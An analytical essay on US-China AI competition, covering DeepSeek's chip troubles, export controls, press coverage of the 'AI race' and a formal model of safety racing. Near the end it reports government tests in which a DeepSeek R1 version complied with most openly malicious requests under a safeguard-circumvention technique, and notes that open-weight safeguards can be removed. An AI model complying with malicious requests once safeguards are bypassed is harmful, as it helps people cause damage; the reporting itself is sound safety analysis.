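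Slow links between chips cause a similar problem, because the chips in a training run wait for each other's results at every step. The software problem was probably worse for DeepSeek than for most companies, because its engineers had tuned V3's training closely to Nvidia's hardware and would have had to redo much of this work for Ascend. Small numerical errors that hardly affect a single answer can also build up over weeks of training until the model stops improving.

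DeepSeek released its V4 model on 24 April 2026, more than eight months after the FT's report. V4 supported Huawei's chips, but a US official said DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's. Both points fit the division of work between the two companies' chips that the FT had described. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also concluded DeepSeek had probably suffered a failed training run.

This evidence does not confirm the FT's account. ChinaTalk's conclusion is an inference, and the official works for a government with an interest in showing that Chinese laboratories depend on American hardware. Support for Huawei chips is also weak evidence of how a model was trained, because a company can adapt a finished model to almost any chip. Still, V4 was a fair test of that account. A model trained on Ascend chips would have shown that DeepSeek had overcome the problem within months, but nothing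 about V4 suggested it was trained that way.

If the official is right, it's unclear how DeepSeek got access to the chips. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that this training may have happened in data centres outside China. Whether renting computing capacity there was lawful before November 2026 is disputed, and Morrison Foerster considers the new rule's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

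### China's order on the RTX Pro 6000D

The FT reported on 17 September 2025 that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia had made the chip for the Chinese market and could legally sell it there. The FT cited people with knowledge of the order and said some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. Huang, who was in London at the time, did not dispute the story and said he was disappointed.

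The paper later corrected its article by removing the word "all". The correction matters because an order to some companies about one product is much narrower than a ban on everything Nvidia sells. Readers who saw only the first version could easily have believed that China had closed its market to Nvidia.

According to the FT, Chinese officials had concluded that domestic chips were now as good as the ones Nvidia could legally sell in China. This is more plausible than a claim to match Nvidia's best chips, because the ones it could sell in China were weakened. It is also compatible with DeepSeek's trouble on Ascend chips a month earlier, because a chip may match the RTX Pro 6000D on its own and still perform badly in a cluster of thousands.

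Beijing's later treatment of the H200 shows that the September order was part of a wider policy. The H200 is good enough that Chinese laboratories badly want it, but the authorities held back most shipments. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware. Beijing did let some H200s in, and Chinese regulators seem to be rationing American chips according to how badly domestic companies need them.

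### What the reporting implies for export controls

People who think the controls fail can cite the smuggling investigations and the Chinese distributor who told the FT that "given the huge profit, arbitrators will always find a way". The same evidence also supports stricter enforcement. The FT reported in July 2025 that smugglers had found routes through South-East Asia, and that the Commerce Department was discussing imposing controls on countries such as Thailand as soon as that September. The licence requirement for Thailand and its neighbours arrived 14 months later.

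Chinese companies may also have been getting much more computing from foreign data centres than from smuggled chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44bn to $62bn next year, six to eight times the value of all the chips in the Megaspeed allegation. The comparison is rough, because it relies on one bank's forecast and the rules will also affect buyers with no connection to China.

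Supporters of the controls can answer that, even with leaks, the controls can raise a competitor's costs and slow it down. Smuggled chips cost several times their original price. DeepSeek's experience also supports their argument. Under Chinese pressure to use domestic chips, the company tried to train on Ascend, was delayed, and went back to Nvidia.

Huang has argued for years that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese rivals. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but his argument should still be judged on its merits. He argues that companies that can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, which gives Huawei the income and customers it needs to improve. On this view, Washington should let China buy good chips and keep its developers dependent on Nvidia's software.

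The H200 tested that policy, with poor results. Washington allowed the sales. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals, sometimes over the objections of other departments, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Beijing refused most of the chips anyway. If the Reuters estimate is right, the stock held in Hong Kong was more than twice the number of chips in the Megaspeed allegation, so a Chinese decision kept more computing power out of China than that network is accused of bringing in.

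Huang's side could reasonably reply that three years of changing American rules gave Beijing good reason to regard Nvidia as an unreliable supplier, and that a policy which might have kept China dependent in 2022 may have come too late by 2026. The FT's reporting can't settle this, because nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have improved without the controls. But it suggests that easing them now would not by itself stop China from building substitutes.

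On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to a report carried by AsiaOne that month. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, which should include the models DeepSeek has published so far. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, so DeepSeek might eventually need Beijing's permission to release a model the way it released R1.

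## The AI race narrative and the arguments about safety and policy

Jensen Huang and his opponents disagree about selling chips to China, but both sides usually present their policy as the way for the United States to win the AI race. The same narrative runs through the long feature that the FT published soon after the DeepSeek shock and that The Irish Times reprinted on 6 February 2025.

### Who spoke in the February 2025 feature

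The Financial Times asked whether China had caught up at a time when many people in the field claimed to be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which machines match human intelligence. Some American policymakers believe that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a lasting advantage, which would make being a few months behind more serious than in an ordinary product market, where it costs a company some sales.

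The people interviewed differed on how China compared with the United States. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said the two countries were "neck and neck". Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, described DeepSeek as one of China's fast followers and said that only a model that pushed the frontier would change the competition. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thought R1 showed that better software could partly make up for China's shortage of chips, but not that China was pulling ahead. Toner's description has proved more accurate than Schmidt's. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

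Several of the speakers had something to gain. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls, warned that China might put more talent and money into military uses of AI and take "a commanding lead on the global stage". Mark Zuckerberg wanted an American open model to become the world's standard, and his company, Meta, made the best-known one. The FT noted that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who called for a common safety structure for AI, advises OpenAI's Sam Altman. Schmidt had chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for more government spending on AI and tighter export controls. Toner and Zhang had less at stake and gave the most cautious assessments, though several designers of the export controls had spent time at Toner's research centre.

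The feature quoted only two people from inside the Chinese industry: Liang, in an interview from the year before, and an unnamed investor. It quoted no Chinese official, so readers learned very little about what the Chinese government said it wanted from AI, though they learned a good deal about what Americans thought China wanted.

### Two mistakes about DeepSeek's costs

The writers described the $5.6m as DeepSeek's claim about "the final training step for R1", but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives it as the cost of training V3. They correctly warned that the figure left out infrastructure and earlier training runs.

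The second mistake, about DeepSeek's prices, was larger. According to the feature, DeepSeek charged 1.4 cents per million generated tokens and Meta charged $2.80, which would make DeepSeek 200 times cheaper. But DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists 1.4 cents as the charge for cached input, which is text from customers that the system has recently processed and can reuse without repeating the calculation. Generated text cost about 20 times as much even at V3's promotional rate, and far more for R1. The V3 prices below come from TechNode (2025) and the R1 prices from DeepSeek's release note (2025).

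| Price per million tokens | V3, until 8 February 2025 | V3, from 9 February | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.014 | $0.068 | $0.14 |
| New input | $0.14 | $0.27 | $0.55 |
| Output | $0.27 | $1.09 | $2.19 |

If the FT's figure for Meta is right, V3 cost about a tenth as much as Meta's model until the promotion ended, two days after the Irish Times printed the article. R1, the model that had alarmed investors, was only 22% cheaper than Meta's. Reasoning models also generate many more tokens per answer, so R1 could easily have cost more for each answer. DeepSeek was still cheap compared with OpenAI's reasoning models, but the feature's comparison exaggerated its price advantage.

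### Huang and Smith on who is winning

On 5 November 2025, on the sidelines of the FT's Future of AI Summit in London, Huang told the newspaper that "China is going to win the AI race". He also complained that American states were considering rules that could add up to 50 new regulations, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Late the same day he posted a milder statement on X, writing that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital that America win by "winning developers worldwide". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race* carried both remarks.

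Huang's two statements can both be true, because the first is a forecast and the second describes the present. But he gave no date and did not define winning, so it is hard to imagine what would prove him wrong. Both statements also suited Nvidia, which wanted lighter regulation at home and permission to sell to Chinese developers. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the forecast still started a debate in the industry about whether China was pulling ahead.

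Huang was more specific later that month at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said an AI data centre in the United States takes about three years to go from breaking ground to a working supercomputer. According to Paoli (2025), he thought China was ahead in construction and energy and the United States in chips. These claims can be checked, and they don't show that either country is ahead overall.

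Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the FT a similar warning in January 2026. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) reported his view that Chinese companies were using government subsidies and cheap open models to undercut their American rivals. heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* also reported the interview, including his call for international development banks to pay for part of the response.

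The article's figures support a weaker claim than its headline. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had only 18% of the AI market in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. DeepSeek's share was much higher in Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%), but it had few American rivals there because American products are restricted or limited.

Microsoft based these estimates on usage data from its own products, so they probably miss many people who use AI only on a phone, and developers who run downloaded models on their own machines. Criddle also quoted Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, who said there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was forging ahead in Africa. But he agreed that cheap open models appealed to African users, and named Meta's Llama alongside the Chinese ones.

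Smith's argument was also commercial, since he wanted development banks to help build data centres and subsidise electricity in Africa, which would enlarge the market for companies like Microsoft. He had used the same language the previous May in his Senate testimony, *Winning the AI race* (Smith, 2025).

### The FT's own commentators

The FT has also published writers who doubt the race narrative. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who advised President Biden on technology and competition, wrote the essay *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (2025). Its introduction called the idea of a final battle with China over AI "part delusion, part lobbying tool for Silicon Valley".

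*Can AI Success Cost the U.S. Its Edge?* (Wu, 2026), written for a New York community newspaper, concluded that the United States was betting on one technology while China spread its money across several. Large American technology companies had spent more than $350bn on AI infrastructure in a year, against an estimated $100bn in China, but China had invested about $940bn in clean energy in 2024. Wu argued that the real race began among American companies in the 2010s, when Google was buying AI laboratories and Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI to compete with it, and that China entered the story later.

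The spending figures support Wu's claim that China has other priorities, but they don't show that AI is a bad bet. He relied partly on the idea that progress in most technologies slows after an early burst, and AI hasn't slowed since he wrote. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, it helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

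The Financial Times column *The US may be running the wrong AI race*, published the same month as Wu's FT essay, accepted the idea of a race but questioned the American strategy. It argued that small, cheap open-weight models might prove a better bet than giant closed ones. The column began with an Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranking that put China ahead in 66 of 74 technologies. The ranking counts highly cited research papers, and the columnist acknowledged that published research doesn't automatically become usable technology. A study by MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face provided more relevant evidence, finding that Chinese open models had overtaken comparable American ones in worldwide adoption.

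These columns show that who is ahead depends on what is being compared. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* separates a race to a benchmark, where the lead changes constantly, from a competition to build the platform that most developers use, which has no end. Toner was talking about the most capable model in February 2025, and Smith about users. The United States can lead in model capability while China gains users.

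### The White House memo on Alibaba

In November 2025 the FT reported that a White House memo provided to the newspaper accused Alibaba of giving technical support to Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. According to Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025), the accusation was that Alibaba gave the government and the People's Liberation Army access to customers' IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records, along with AI services. The memo included declassified top-secret intelligence, according to Malay Mail's *Alibaba shares fall after FT report citing White House memo* (2025).

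The FT said it could not independently verify the claims. Channels TV's *Alibaba Denies Report It Helps China’s Military Target US* (2025) reported that Alibaba called them "completely false". The Chinese embassy in Washington also rejected them. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) reported that the memo did not specify what the military was supposedly targeting.

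A document is better evidence than an unnamed official that the White House made an accusation, but it is no better at showing that the accusation is true, because the reader still has to trust intelligence that nobody outside the government has seen. The FT was open about this, but some readers dropped the qualification. Two days later John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, cited the story as one "detailing how Alibaba works with China's military" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). He had already demanded in May that American exchanges delist Alibaba.

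Alibaba's American shares closed 3.78% lower on the Friday of the report, and its Hong Kong shares rose more than 1% the following Monday, according to CNBC (2025). Investors had reason to sell even if they doubted the memo, because a White House accusation could lead to sanctions.

Later events confirmed that the government was serious about its accusation. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had told Congress five weeks before the FT story that Alibaba belonged on its list of companies aiding the Chinese military. The Pentagon posted a list naming Alibaba in February 2026, withdrew it within minutes without explanation, and formally added the company in June, as Fortune (2026) reported. These events don't confirm the White House memo's specific claims about customer data and American targets. The Pentagon and the White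 House may also have relied on the same intelligence, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

### One narrative, opposite policies

American companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018, when Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make the country fall behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice from that point. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site included a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

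David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, likewise said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. R1 did show that DeepSeek was close behind, but it gave no evidence that the order had slowed any American laboratory. The argument against regulation depends on how the delay a rule would cause compares with the lead American companies have. A month of safety testing would use up most of a six-week lead but only a small part of a one-year lead.

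Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion about safety from the same competition. It argues in a paper that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. When laboratories are close together, each is under pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A longer lead would leave time for precautions and give the US a stronger position in talks with China. Anthropic expects the US lead in computing power to grow, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

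Sacks also wanted to win the race, but he defined winning as the world running on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips to China. The race narrative therefore doesn't determine whether a government should restrict chips or export them, or whether it should test models longer or release them sooner.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to Anthropic in the ChinAI article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer, and cites a paper by Armstrong and colleagues that models an AI race.

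Each laboratory chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Any increase in safety reduces its speed by the same amount, and s is also the probability that its AI causes no catastrophe if it finishes first. The leader starts with an advantage Δ. A laboratory values a safe win at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a safe win by the other side at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a laboratory doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers defeat as bad as catastrophe.

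To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also the value it can expect. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e) × s. It will therefore hold back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader can be this careful, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to cut corners. With a lead of 0.3 and full hostility, s is 0.3. Doubling the lead or halving the hostility raises it to 0.6.

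Anthropic's proposal would widen the lead, while negotiation would aim to reduce the hostility. If chip controls double the lead but they and the rhetoric around them also double the hostility, the leader has no more room to be careful than before. The model omits a lot, including uncertainty about how capable the other side is. Ding points out that under such uncertainty, extra competitors can make a race either more or less dangerous. He also warns that tighter controls could undermine cooperation on using the chips themselves to verify AI agreements.

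### The case against the race narrative, and the reply

The Transformer article, which draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and several colleagues, makes a more basic objection: Chinese policy doesn't look like a race to AGI. The government's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for the technology, concerns the use of AI across industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no move to gather the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. (Transformer's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has itself backed groups that helped shape American export controls, as the article discloses.)

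Ding adds that useful technology spreads slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications and logistics. He disputes Amodei's claim, quoted by the FT in February 2025, that China could turn AI as good as America's into a commanding lead. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, which suggests that China would have trouble spreading AI through its economy even with equally good models.

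Lawfare has published a further objection, that a leader's discoveries help its followers, so faster progress by the leader can also speed up the companies behind it. DeepSeek's history fits this, whether it learned from published research or from OpenAI's outputs.

Anthropic concedes part of the criticism. It writes in its paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and describes an ongoing contest instead, although it later calls the contest "in large part a race for compute". The stronger reply is that Chinese models matter even if China isn't aiming for AGI. A model that can find software vulnerabilities is useful to an army whatever its makers intended, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI, as Transformer acknowledges.

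Ding's historical comparison has a weakness too. He concedes that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, but argues that companies would still need time to reorganise around it. That is a good reason to expect slow adoption across a whole economy, but it applies less to a few laboratories or a military hacking unit, which can change their methods much faster.

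The critics have a stronger case when they argue that the rhetoric harms diplomacy. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

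### Safety in the FT's coverage of the race

Safety gets little space in these FT articles. It comes up near the end of the February 2025 feature, where Mundie describes the US-China AI Dialogue, an unofficial forum founded by Henry Kissinger that was due to meet within 90 days to discuss a shared safety structure. The December column calls Chinese open-weight models "arguably less safe" in a parenthesis. Smith's interview is about markets and democratic values. Articles about competition are a poor guide to how much the FT writes about safety elsewhere, but a reader who relied on these would learn almost nothing about how Chinese laboratories test their models or what Chinese law requires of them.

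Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025, according to Anthropic's paper. It also cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a May 2025 version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Ding notes that Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities might require a laboratory to tell the government about flaws its model finds, but the rules don't make clear whom they cover.

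Official talks have been slow to develop. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering formal discussions on AI, with Scott Bessent leading the American side. The following month, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement. Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

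Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party had long thought about AI in a "very instrumental way", asking what it could do for the party's economic, political and social goals. American negotiators would probably still find people in China who share their fears about AI. Anthropic reports that a growing number of researchers in Chinese labs and policy circles are concerned about the risks, although the labs' safety practices still lag behind those of American labs.
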